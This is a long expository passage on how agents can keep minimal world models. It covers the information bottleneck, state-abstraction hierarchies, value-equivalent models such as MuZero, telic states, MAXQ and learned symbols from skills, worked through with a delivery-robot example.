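A simulation can be smaller than any memory that supports perfect prediction, because it can contain facts that the agent's history does not reveal. A simulation of the tiger problem needs only two states, one for each position of the tiger. A perfect predictor needs a separate state for every possible lead, meaning the number of extra sounds heard from one side. If the left leads by two sounds, the next sound has an 82.9% chance of coming from the left, and if it leads by three, the chance is 84.6%. The lead can grow without limit, so the predictor needs infinitely many states. An agent that only wants points opens a door when the lead reaches two, so it doesn't need to distinguish larger leads.

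After identical states are merged, a simulation may still contain a redundant state, one that behaves like a weighted combination of several others. Rosas and colleagues show how to remove this redundancy by allowing negative "probabilities" inside the model. The predicted outcomes still have ordinary probabilities, but the model no longer has a sequence of states that someone could simulate and inspect. A designer may therefore have to choose between a small model and one that people can interpret. Rosas and colleagues consider only models that reproduce every probability exactly and leave approximate models to later work.

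### The dark room

Some neuroscientists and philosophers give prediction an even larger role. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. It can do this by revising its model or by acting to make the input match its predictions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle extends the idea to all living things.

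In this theory, the surprise of an observation o under a model m is −log P(o | m), so less probable observations are more surprising. *Answering Schrödinger's question* explains that an organism can live only in a small range of conditions, such as a narrow band of body temperatures, and stays alive by avoiding conditions that would be surprising for its kind. The organism can't calculate surprise directly, so it minimises free energy, which is never lower than the surprise.

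An agent that only had to minimise surprise would apparently need no separate goals, but its easiest option would be to find a dark room where nothing changes and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this dark-room problem in 2012, as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Sun and Firestone revived it in 2020, arguing that the usual answers risk making the theory untestable and empty.

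One of these answers is that surprise depends on the model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) argues that animals have prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make conditions such as low blood sugar or dehydration surprising. Most animals would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, so they avoid it. *Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, credits a reply by Van de Cruys and colleagues with explaining how such "optimistic predictions" drive action.

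Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to having enough food and 0.1 to going hungry. The surprise is then 0.15 bits for having enough food and 3.3 bits for going hungry, so an animal that acts to minimize surprise looks for food. But after a few days in an empty room, it has strong evidence that it will go hungry. If it revised its probabilities to match, hunger would no longer be surprising and it would have no reason to leave. This explanation works only if the animal keeps assigning a high probability to having enough food despite the evidence.

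An expectation of this kind functions as a goal, because it ranks the possible outcomes and the animal acts to bring about the ones at the top. Seth and colleagues describe their approach as "reconstruing goals and rewards as prior expectations". *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also distinguishes agents without preferences, which minimise free energy by making their models fit their surroundings, from agents with preferences, which also have to obtain the observations they prefer.

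Seth and colleagues put more weight on curiosity. An agent that wants to keep surprise low over a long period should first learn about its surroundings, even if exploring them is surprising at first. They use a quantity called expected free energy, with one part that favours fulfilling prior beliefs and another that favours gaining information. The second part gives the animal a reason to leave the room even when it isn't looking for food. But once it has learned all it can about its surroundings, only its prior beliefs can keep it from returning to the room.

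Sun and Firestone objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't seem useful even in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such cases in detail. They regard the free energy principle as a framework that cannot itself be tested, but point to specific models built on it that make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements. That is a reasonable defence of those models, but the framework can still accommodate almost any behaviour. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* explains foraging by proposing that animals expect to explore and would be surprised if they did not. Unless researchers can measure that expectation separately from the behaviour, it explains no more than a desire to explore would.

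A bat and a person in the same cave could make identical predictions about what they will see, hear and feel if they stay for another day. Those predictions don't explain why the person would still head for the exit.

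## What a goal lets an agent ignore, from 1999

A memory designed only for prediction keeps every difference that affects the future, including many that have no bearing on what the agent should do. An agent with a goal can drop these too, if it can tell which differences are relevant. Information theory originally didn't help with this, because Claude Shannon, who founded it in the 1940s, studied how to transmit messages and deliberately set aside what they were worth to the recipient.

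### Relevance as information about something else

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, defined the relevant information in a signal as the information it gives about a second signal. A recording of speech contains words, an accent, a pitch and background noise. If the second signal is a transcript, the words are relevant and the voice is not, but the voice matters most if the second signal is the speaker's identity. An earlier approach, rate distortion theory, requires someone to decide in advance how bad each kind of error is. Tishby and colleagues objected that this amounts to choosing the relevant features by hand, and that for speech nobody knows the right choice.

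Let X be the input, Y the second signal and T the summary of X that the agent keeps. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits by which knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. The best summary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how much information the summary stores about the input, and the second rewards information about Y, with β setting the second term's weight relative to the first. At β = 0 the best summary puts every input in one group, and as β grows it draws finer distinctions. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) explains that the method allows some loss because, for most probability distributions, no exact smallest summary exists.

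Tishby and colleagues also derived a formula for the best summary. How it summarizes an input depends only on the probabilities that the input implies for Y, so it summarizes two inputs the same way if they imply the same probabilities. If X is the agent's history and Y is everything that could follow, the method treats all the histories in one causal state alike. Choosing a narrower Y lets the agent merge more histories.

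Suppose the delivery robot must reach an office at the end of a corridor. The door to the corridor is open or locked, the floor beyond it is wet or dry, and the walls are red or blue. If the eight combinations are equally likely, a full description takes 3 bits. The robot goes through the door if it is open and takes the stairs if it is locked, so it needs only 1 bit to choose its route.

Now suppose the robot must deliver coffee without spilling it. It has to go slowly if the door is open and the floor is wet, but if the door is locked, it still has to take the stairs, whatever the floor is like. The three groups have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the robot might also have to fetch paint that matches the walls, each group splits in two.

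| Task | Differences the robot needs | Groups | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe everything | Door, floor, colour | 8 | 3 |
| Reach the office | Door | 2 | 1 |
| Deliver coffee unspilled | Door, and the floor if the door is open | 3 | 1.5 |
| Deliver coffee or fetch paint | The same, plus the colour | 6 | 2.5 |

Even with both tasks, the robot never needs to know about the floor behind a locked door.

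Relevance can also be a matter of degree, rather than only whether a difference changes the best action, as in the table. Let Y be whether the robot would arrive on time by the corridor. Suppose it always would if the door is open and the floor is dry, would 90% of the time if the door is open and the floor is wet, and never would if the door is locked. Storing the state of the door takes 1 bit and gives 0.855 bits of information about Y, so it is worthwhile if β is above about 1.2. Also storing whether the floor is wet when the door is open takes another half a bit and gives only 0.026 bits more, so it is worthwhile only if β is above about 19.

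Bits are a poor measure of harm, however. If a floor panel is missing on one trip in a thousand, knowing whether it is missing gives on average at most 0.011 bits about whether the robot will fall, even if a fall would destroy the robot. Value-guided construal also penalizes complexity, but it measures the benefit in points rather than bits. The bottleneck method takes Y and the probabilities connecting it to X as given, so an agent can't use it to decide what to care about.

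Some researchers have used the method to explain how deep neural networks learn. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites later work by Saxe and colleagues, who argued that the results supporting this explanation came from one particular set-up and do not hold in general. The dispute is about how networks behave, so it does not affect the definition of relevance.

### Five levels of state abstraction

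The corridor example involves a single choice. When one action leads to further choices, merging two states can also spoil the agent's plans for reaching those states. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified earlier researchers' state-merging rules into five types. They summarise these types in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Markov decision processes), a short paper on reusing abstractions from one task in another.

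| What merged states must share | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewards and transitions | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| 2. The value of each action under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| 3. The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
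| 4. A best action and its value | Finds a best policy | Scores may never settle, but the top-scoring actions are still best |
| 5. A best action | Can give a worse policy | Can settle on a worse policy |

The strictest rule is bisimulation. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it, two states s₁ and s₂ belong together if, for every action a and every group of states G,

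R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)  and  P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

Here R is the reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability of moving from s into group G. Bisimulation already lets the agent ignore many details. If the wall colour never affects rewards or movement, the robot can ignore it, although it would need to keep track of the colour to predict its next camera image.

To see how the levels differ, suppose a porter always unlocks the door after four minutes. The robot earns 10 points for delivering the coffee and loses 1 for each minute it takes. The corridor takes two minutes when dry and four when wet, and the stairs take five. If the door is locked, taking the stairs is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. Waiting is worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points if the floor is dry and 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 if it is wet.

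The first three levels now require four groups, or 2 bits, because the robot must distinguish a wet floor from a dry one even behind a locked door, where waiting would turn out differently. The fourth level still allows three groups, because taking the stairs is the best action in both cases and has the same value. But waiting has no single correct score in the merged state. A Q-learning robot would push the score towards 4 on some days and towards 2 on others, and the average could keep drifting as the robot changed how it explores.

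The fifth level fails in another way. Suppose a robot chooses between a left corridor that leads to 10 points and a right corridor that leads to 4, and it loses a point for the extra minute it takes to reach the left one. Once the robot is in either corridor, the best action is to keep going, so the fifth level merges them. A planner that averages the two assigns 7 points to both and sends the robot right to save the minute, so the robot earns 4 points instead of 9. The merged states could still store the best policy, which is to turn left and then keep going. Ordinary planning can't find that policy, though Walsh and colleagues note that a method that searches through whole policies might.

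Their example is a grid with a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. The agent can raise either one, but this never helps. Raising the counter always loses 1 point, while raising the colour loses more points the higher the colour already is. To preserve the value of every action, the agent can therefore drop the counter but must track the colour. To preserve only the best action and its value, it can drop the colour too and keep only its position. If d is 10, the first step reduces the states for each square of the grid from 100 to 10, and the second reduces them to 1. The fifth rule also drops the vertical position, and planning then produces a worse policy.

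All five rules require exact matches. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out that exact abstraction offers no savings in an environment where no two situations are exactly alike. They studied rules that merge nearly identical states, with a limit on how much the agent can lose. For a single choice, if each action's value differs by at most half a point between the merged states, the average for an action is wrong by at most half a point. The agent could overrate one action and underrate another by that much, so it loses at most 1 point. These errors can add up over a long series of choices.

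### Models that only need the right values

Besides merging states, an agent can simplify its model by allowing false predictions that don't harm its decisions. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is safe.

Many planning methods start with a guess v at the value of every state and improve it by looking one step ahead. For a policy π, the improved value of state s is

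(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

where E is the average over the actions a that the policy might take and the states s′ that might follow. This is called a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every combination. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions would gain nothing by switching from one model to the other.

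For example, a faulty lift might take the robot to the second or the fourth floor with equal probability. If the second floor is worth 4 points, the third 6 and the fourth 8, the lift is worth 6 points on average. A model that predicts the third floor every time also gives 6, so the two models are value equivalent even though the false one is wrong on every trip. A second function, for a parcel addressed to the third floor, gives 6 points there and nothing elsewhere. With this function, the lift is worth 0 under the true model and 6 under the false one, so adding it means the models are no longer equivalent.

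Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of adequate models can only shrink as policies and functions are added. Only the true model works for every policy and function. They also calculated an upper limit on the number of free quantities in the transition model. In a world with 1,000 places and four actions, if the policies between them cover every action in every place, each function that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones lowers this limit by 4,000, so it reaches zero after 1,000 such functions.

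This matters most when the agent's model is too small to be accurate everywhere. The usual way to fit a model is to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues showed that this can select a model that gives wrong values even when another model of the same size would give the right ones. A robot that can track only one feature of the building might predict more of what it sees by tracking the wall colour, but it would plan better by tracking the door.

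The principle also explains why it can be hard to infer what an agent knows from what it values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) notes that different world models can produce identical values, so an agent trained on one reward need not encode a unique model. It hypothesizes that the values an agent learns for a rich enough set of goals determine a unique model.

### MuZero and Dreamer

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. It matched the best specialised programs at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. One part of MuZero converts the current position or screen into a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning it learns in training. A second part takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third estimates the value of a latent state and the probability of choosing each action there. MuZero then uses this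 model to search through possible sequences of actions.

During training, MuZero runs its model alongside a recorded stretch of play and compares three predictions with targets. The predicted reward should match the real one, the predicted value should match the rewards that followed plus an estimate of later ones, and the predicted action probabilities should match how often the search tried each action. The model does not have to reconstruct the screen, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises.

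The Dreamer programs, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, also predict ahead in latent states and train a policy on imagined experience. But their main training signal is how well they reconstruct the image from the latent state. *TaskSense* (2026) warns that this can lead them to encode visual details irrelevant to the task, which makes them less robust to distractions. If a television were playing in the office lobby, a Dreamer robot would have a reason to represent the programme, while a MuZero robot would have one only if the programme helped it predict rewards, values or its own actions.

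In theory, this makes MuZero's approach look more efficient. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. In all three tasks, the outcome of an action was certain. They then gave the model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total.

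MuZero's predictions were accurate for a step or two but got worse further ahead, even for the policy that had produced the training data. They were also worse for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. When a model from early in training was used to evaluate the better policy the agent learned later, the errors were large in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This is a problem for planning, which is supposed to find good actions that the agent doesn't yet take.

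He and colleagues next made MuZero search without its usual guidance, trying all actions evenly and using random play to estimate what came later. This partly worked for the pole but failed completely in the other two games. When the learned action probabilities guided the search again, planning with the model did somewhat better than acting directly on those probabilities in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but no better in Breakout. The guidance keeps the search close to actions MuZero already favours, which are also those its model predicts best. Planning did help the full program, but these tests removed its learned values, so they show how little the model could contribute without them.

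Models that predict probabilities have a separate problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) showed that training in MuZero's style can favour a false model over the true one. Suppose the faulty lift goes to the second floor on 60% of trips and the fourth on 40%, and the model can predict only these two floors. Training draws a floor from the model, compares its value with the value of the floor the lift reached, and squares the difference. The true model guesses the wrong floor 48% of the time, and each wrong guess has a squared error of 16, so its average error is 7.68. A model that always predicts the second floor is wrong 40% of the time, so its average error is 6.4. Training therefore favours the false model, even though that model values the lift at 4 points instead of the correct 5.6.

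The difference arises because the true model's own variability adds to its error. Voelcker and colleagues correct for this by drawing several predictions, estimating how much the predictions vary and subtracting that amount. The true model's error in the example then falls to 3.84, while the other's stays at 6.4. This corrects the model but not the values of individual states, because MuZero's method can still pull the values of the two floors towards each other. Voelcker and colleagues recommend learning the values separately. They also prove that a model without randomness can be enough to predict values one step ahead, though in some environments a probabilistic model performed better.

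### Success with a poor model

Newer systems also succeed with inaccurate models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared three of them on simple physical tasks. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards and values, much as MuZero does. LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, then plans with them. The researchers scored how closely the latent states each system predicted matched those it computed from what really happened, with 100% for a perfect match.

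One task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it. TD-MPC2's predictions scored 97.4% after ten steps when it received exact positions and speeds and 29.6% when it received images, but it could still solve the task from images. LeWM's predictions scored 96.7% from images, but it earned a reward of 151, compared with 757 when it received exact positions and speeds. Its predictions were good over a short period, but swinging the pole up takes longer. Across 30 tasks, a version of TD-MPC2 showed no correlation between reward and accuracy.

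A low score doesn't necessarily make a model inadequate, since a value-equivalent model can be wrong about things that don't affect value. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict rewards, values and actions, and planned with its latent predictions alone. Reward then fell sharply on the image-based pole and pendulum tasks, because the removed parts had been making up for a poor model. The researchers present these results as counterexamples from simple, predictable environments, not as proof that all such models fail.

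How much of the world enters a model may depend on how many different things the agent has to predict. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) trained a model similar to DreamerV3 on images that contained four slowly changing hidden quantities and a far more conspicuous distraction. The model stored as many of the hidden quantities as there were independent predictions about them in its training, from one to four. When it was trained on a single value target, a simple readout could recover only 10% of the variation in all four quantities, compared with 76.5% when the model had to predict all four. Giving the single target more weight did not help.

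A robot with one goal therefore has little need to store more than that goal requires, but adding goals gives it more values to predict. Goals only add information that the model would otherwise leave out. When all four quantities were plainly visible in every image, the model stored them through reconstruction alone, and adding a reward made no difference.

Goals can also lead a model to learn something that prediction alone leaves out. In another of Vakalis's experiments, a model could have cut its total prediction error by only about 0.3% by working out a hidden number from a series of observations. None of the five models trained only to predict learned the number, but the same kind of model could learn it when also trained to report it. A real predictor may miss such a small gain, though an ideal one would not.

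Leaving things out becomes a problem when the goal changes. A robot that has learned only the three groups it needs for coffee can't fetch matching paint, because it has no record of the colour. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, observe that learned models are generally tied to the task they were trained on. In their design, the model still reconstructs observations, but the reward depends only on a set of labelled features. The agent can adapt to a new reward without further experience if that reward depends on the same features. If the robot's features were the door, the floor and the colour, it could fetch matching paint but couldn't find the warmest room.

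### Starting from the goal

All these methods assume that the world has a true set of states, and then determine which of them an agent may merge or misdescribe. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, drop this assumption. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who argued that people group things under one concept because those things serve the same purpose. On this view, a thirsty person counts objects as cups because they can all be used for drinking, not because they share some underlying similarity.

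Amir and colleagues start with experiences, their term for histories. Because a policy's results may be uncertain, they consider probability distributions over experiences. A goal ranks these distributions, and a telic state (from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "purpose") is a group of distributions that the goal ranks equally.

In one example, six routes lead from your home to a park. If you care only about getting to the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want a coffee on the way, they split into the routes that pass the café and those that don't. The goal determines both how the routes are grouped and which group is better, so the description and evaluation of the world arise together.

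This is more flexible than attaching a reward to each state. Suppose a rat gets food only after visiting several places in order, within certain time limits. A conventional agent needs extra state variables for the places it has visited and the time that has passed. In the telic account, all experiences that meet the conditions are grouped together. Amir and colleagues predict that agents built this way would learn such tasks faster, but the prediction assumes that the rat already has a detailed representation of its goal.

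The theory has a problem when it allows for small differences. Real experiences rarely have exactly the same chance of success, so Amir and colleagues let the agent treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances differ by no more than a set amount. If that amount is 5 percentage points, a policy with a 50% chance of success is equivalent to one with 54%, and the 54% policy is equivalent to one with 58%, but the 50% and 58% policies are not equivalent. Equivalence then no longer sorts distributions into separate groups, which the definition of a telic state requires.

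A telic state also falls short of a world model in the strict sense. To choose an action, the agent estimates from its history which telic state it is probably in. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate discards information, and that the agent's history may still matter even after the estimate is made. For example, knowing that you are on a route with a café doesn't tell you what you will find if you turn left at the next corner.

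An agent can't tell which telic state a policy belongs to unless it can predict what the policy will lead to. That prediction requires knowledge of the environment, because the probability of an experience depends on both the policy, which determines the actions, and the environment, which determines the observations. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and they set aside how it learns or updates that model.

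A longer-term goal might extend the account to cover this kind of learning. Suppose you walk to the park by a route without a café and pass a sign for a new one that has opened two streets away. For today's goal, this walk belongs with all the others that ended without coffee. But the sign should change your route tomorrow, so grouping this walk with the others would be aliasing. A goal such as having coffee every morning would rank policies that use signs above those that ignore them, but you could only know this if you already knew how signs relate to cafés.

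The rats in Spence and Lippitt's Y-shaped maze pose the same problem. If their only goal at first was to get back to the other rats, both arms belonged to the same telic state. The telic account can explain why the rats separated the arms once they were hungry or thirsty, provided they already knew what each arm contained. Including their likely future goals would separate the arms from the start, but a rat can't work out which arm has the water just from knowing that it will be thirsty one day.

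## How a hierarchy of goals divides the model, from 1960

Agents usually have several goals at once, with short-term goals serving longer-term ones. A thirsty rat in a maze, for example, wants water, so it must reach the end of one arm, and to get there it must keep taking steps. Each goal requires different information, so an agent may be able to divide its model of the world into parts and use only a few of them at a time.

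### Nested plans

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described behaviour as a set of nested plans in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. In their best-known example, someone driving in a nail checks whether its head is flush with the wood, hammers if it sticks up, checks again, and stops once it is flush. They called this a TOTE unit, short for test, operate, test, exit, and its test concerns only the nail. The hammering contains smaller TOTE units for lifting the hammer until it is high enough and bringing it down until it strikes, and their tests concern only the hammer.

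The online essay *Hierarchical planning* gives an everyday example. Someone who needs groceries plans to cycle to the supermarket, not to tense a particular muscle at 43% intensity. Once they choose "go to the store", that becomes the goal of a more detailed plan, with actions such as putting on shoes. The levels need not be strictly ordered. If the bike's light fails on the way, the rider may decide to buy batteries, and the plan for that again includes going to the store.

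In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), William Powers built a similar hierarchy out of error-controlled regulators like the room thermostat, each with its own target. Only the lowest regulators drive the muscles. The others act by setting targets for the level below. If the delivery robot had an arm, it could open a door in this way:

| Level | What it perceives | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
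| Deliver the parcel | Which room the robot is in | Target: door open |
| Open the door | Whether the door is open | Target: handle down |
| Turn the handle | The handle's angle | Target: arm position |
| Move the arm | The angles of the joints | Power to the motors |

If the handle is stiff, the lowest level increases the power until the arm reaches its target, and no other level has to detect the stiffness. But if the handle is jammed, a higher level must detect that the door is still closed, or the robot will keep pushing.

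Like a thermostat, this hierarchy can work without predicting anything. But to choose between the door and the stairs, the robot needs to compare what each would lead to.

### Options and their models

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, brought extended actions of this kind into reinforcement learning. They defined an option as a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The option "open the door", for example, can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. The policy only has to cover situations in which the option might run, so a routine for docking with a charger may need to work only when the charger is in sight.

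To plan with an option, an agent needs to predict where it will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will bring on the way. For an option that starts in state s and lasts k steps, the model has two parts:

R(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

P(s′ | s) = Σ γᵏ p(s′, k)

Here p(s′, k) is the probability that the option ends in state s′ after k steps, and the sum is over every k. The discount factor γ makes later endings count less.

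Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, γ is 0.9, and opening the door is equally likely to take two steps or four. The average discounted reward along the way is −2.67. The ending has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.73. If being at the open door is worth 10 points, choosing the option is worth 7.33 − 2.67 = 4.66 points. The robot can calculate this without predicting the handle's angle along the way.

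Sutton and colleagues tested planning with options in a simulated building of four rooms, divided into squares. The agent could move one square at a time, or use options that took it to either doorway of its current room. The planning method started from the value of the goal, a doorway, and worked outwards. After two rounds, planning with single moves had reached only the squares within two moves of the goal, while planning with the doorway options had found a value for every square.

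When the goal was in the middle of a room, none of the doorway options ended there, so the agent also needed single moves to reach it. A coarse model of this kind therefore works well for some goals but does not cover others. Adding more options does not always help, since considering too many can slow planning.

Options shorten plans, but they do not by themselves simplify the description of the world. The model of the option "open the door" still takes a full state as input, including the colour of the walls and the position of every chair.

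### What each subtask can ignore

Thomas Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), worked out when an agent can ignore a variable in one part of a task and still use it in another. His main example is a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four places and wants to go to one of the same four. The passenger can also be inside the taxi, so there are 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations and 4 destinations, which makes 500 states. The taxi has six actions, so ordinary Q-learning would store 3,000 scores.

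Dietterich divided the taxi's job into fetching the passenger and delivering them, both of which involve navigating to a place. The passenger's destination matters only during delivery. While the taxi is navigating to a given place, it doesn't matter whether anyone is on board.

An ordinary score mixes all of this together. MAXQ, Dietterich's method, splits it in two:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

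V(a, s) is the reward the taxi expects while it carries out subtask a from state s, and C(i, s, a) is the reward it expects afterwards while it completes the larger task i. Suppose each action loses 1 point and a successful delivery earns 20. The passenger is one square away, and the destination is seven squares beyond that. Fetching the passenger takes one move and a pick-up, so V is −2. Delivery takes seven moves and a drop-off, so C is 20 − 8 = 12. The total, 10, depends on both the taxi's starting point and the destination, but V is the same for any destination and C is the same for any starting point.

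Dietterich proved that the agent can safely leave things out under five conditions:

| Condition | What the taxi can leave out |
|---|---|
| Within a subtask, a variable affects neither the rewards nor how the other variables change | The passenger's location and destination, while navigating |
| A variable doesn't affect the average immediate reward for a single action | The whole state, for a move, because every move loses 1 point |
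| A subtask has the same outcome wherever it starts | The taxi's starting square, when estimating what remains after fetching |
| Finishing a subtask always finishes the larger task | Any estimate of what remains after delivery |
| A subtask cannot run in certain states | Any estimate for delivery when the taxi is empty |

These savings reduce the number of values MAXQ stores for the taxi from 14,000, more than four times as many as Q-learning stores, to 632. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich reported experiments in which MAXQ usually had to ignore variables to work well.

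The delivery robot can treat its door handle the same way. The handle's angle affects what happens only while "open the door" is active, so navigation can ignore it. The level above can represent only whether the door is open, as long as opening always ends the same way. But if some handle positions make the door much slower to open, the robot needs to estimate that delay to choose between the door and the stairs. The third condition also usually fails when rewards are discounted for arriving later, because the starting point affects how long the subtask takes even if it always ends in the same place.

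A subtask can also leave out too much. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal that is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. Suppose the robot starts four moves from the upper door and two from the lower. If its subtask is only to leave the room as quickly as possible, it takes the lower door and needs 2 + 6 = 8 moves, while the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6. The designer could correct this by making the upper door worth −2 within the subtask and the lower door −6. But these values are right for only one goal, so the robot could no longer reuse the subtask on every trip. Dietterich accepted occasional detours so that an agent could learn a subtask once and reuse it for different goals.

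### Symbols that follow from skills

MAXQ relies on a programmer to choose the subtasks. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) started with a robot that already has a set of skills (options) and worked out what the robot must represent to plan with them.

They give the example of a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. The task could take place on a small grid, on a huge grid, or in a real room with cameras and motors. If the robot has skills for approaching the key, picking it up, approaching the lock and opening it, all three versions need the same four facts, because the skills deal with everything else. Those facts are whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it is holding the key, and whether the lock is open.

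For the general case, let Z be the set of states in which the robot might start, and let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which its first and second skills can run. The robot can be certain of completing the first step only if every state in Z is also in I₁. Now let Z₁ be the set of all states that the first skill might lead to from Z, which Konidaris and colleagues call its image. The robot can be certain of being able to run the second skill only if every state in Z₁ is in I₂. A two-step plan is therefore sure to work exactly when

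Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". Longer plans repeat the second test for each further skill.

Suppose the delivery robot's "approach the door" skill always stops between 40 and 60 centimetres from the door, and its "open the door" skill works from anywhere between 30 and 70. The robot can safely plan to run the second skill after the first without knowing the exact distance. It needs only a symbol for "within reach of the handle", which covers every distance from 30 to 70 centimetres. If the first skill sometimes stopped at 80 centimetres, the two ranges would still overlap, but the plan might fail.

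Konidaris and colleagues proved that a robot can tell whether any plan is feasible if it can represent the conditions under which each skill can run and compute each skill's image. The image is the set of states that the skill could lead to from a given set of starting states. Both abilities are necessary, because any other correct test would have to draw the same distinctions. The researchers treat a goal as one more skill, which does nothing and can run only once the robot has reached the goal. A new goal may therefore require a new symbol, but the existing symbols don't have to change.

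In the worst case, a skill's image (the set of states it can lead to) is so irregular that no compact description of it exists. The method is practical when each skill leads from many starting points to a small set of results. It also helps if each skill changes only a few things. For example, opening a door leaves the parcel in the robot's gripper, so "door open" and "holding the parcel" can be separate symbols.

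A robot needs different symbols for different skills, even in the same room. Konidaris and colleagues describe a robot that crosses a room by driving to the middle of one wall or another. It needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it instead follows the walls and stops at corners and doors, it needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner". Similarly, if the delivery robot had an arm long enough to open the door from 90 centimetres away, "within reach" would cover more states.

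This result applies to agents that plan by combining skills in sequence. It does not show that every successful agent must plan, and a robot that ran only one fixed sequence of skills could manage with fewer symbols. The proof also assumes that the robot must be able to judge every possible plan, much as Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem relies on a variety of tasks.

### A robot that learned its own symbols

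Skills sometimes fail, so Konidaris and colleagues extended the theory from sets of states to probability distributions over states. An agent can use the resulting symbols to calculate a plan's chance of success and expected reward. In a simulated treasure game, an agent learned such symbols from 4,000 runs of randomly chosen skills. It then worked out in less than a fifth of a second how to fetch the treasure and return home, which requires at least 42 skills in a row.

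The researchers then tried the method on a real two-armed robot called Anathema Device. Its room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle and a switch. The switch controlled a lamp inside the cupboard. When the lamp was on, it was too bright for the robot to detect the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked the switch, and the robot could not open either container while it was holding the bottle. The robot had skills for moving between the containers, opening and closing them, turning the switch, and picking up and putting down the bottle, but nobody had told it about these constraints.

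After 167 runs of these skills, the robot had reduced its depth images, position and joint angles to a handful of symbols and 12 rules. The researchers could interpret the symbols as facts such as "at the cupboard", "cupboard open" and "bottle in the cooler". The symbol for an open cupboard applies whether the switch is up or down and wherever the bottle is. The robot has no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard because it doesn't need one. If the bottle is in neither the cooler nor the gripper, it must be in the cupboard.

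The researchers gave the robot two tasks, and it found plans for them in 5 and 4 milliseconds. The first was to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle there, went to the cupboard, turned off the lamp and opened the cupboard door. Then it went back for the bottle. Planning this far ahead would be very difficult in terms of pixels and motor commands.

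Konidaris and colleagues call the demonstration very limited. They designed the room to be simple and chose by hand which skills the robot practised. The learned rules also contained mistakes. An error in compressing the images led one rule to give a 4% chance that driving to the cupboard would flip the switch. The theory also assumes that the robot can observe everything relevant, which it could not do when a closed door hid the bottle. The researchers therefore gave the robot a simple memory that kept its last view of any hidden area. The skills determine which distinctions the symbols must make, but the robot still needs a record of its past to know which symbols currently apply.

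### Where subgoals come from

If skills determine symbols, an agent needs some way to choose its skills. It may choose them partly by finding subgoals that make planning easier. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone walking from work to the post office, a trip they have rarely made. They know a café on the way, so they may find it easier to plan a route to the café and another from there.

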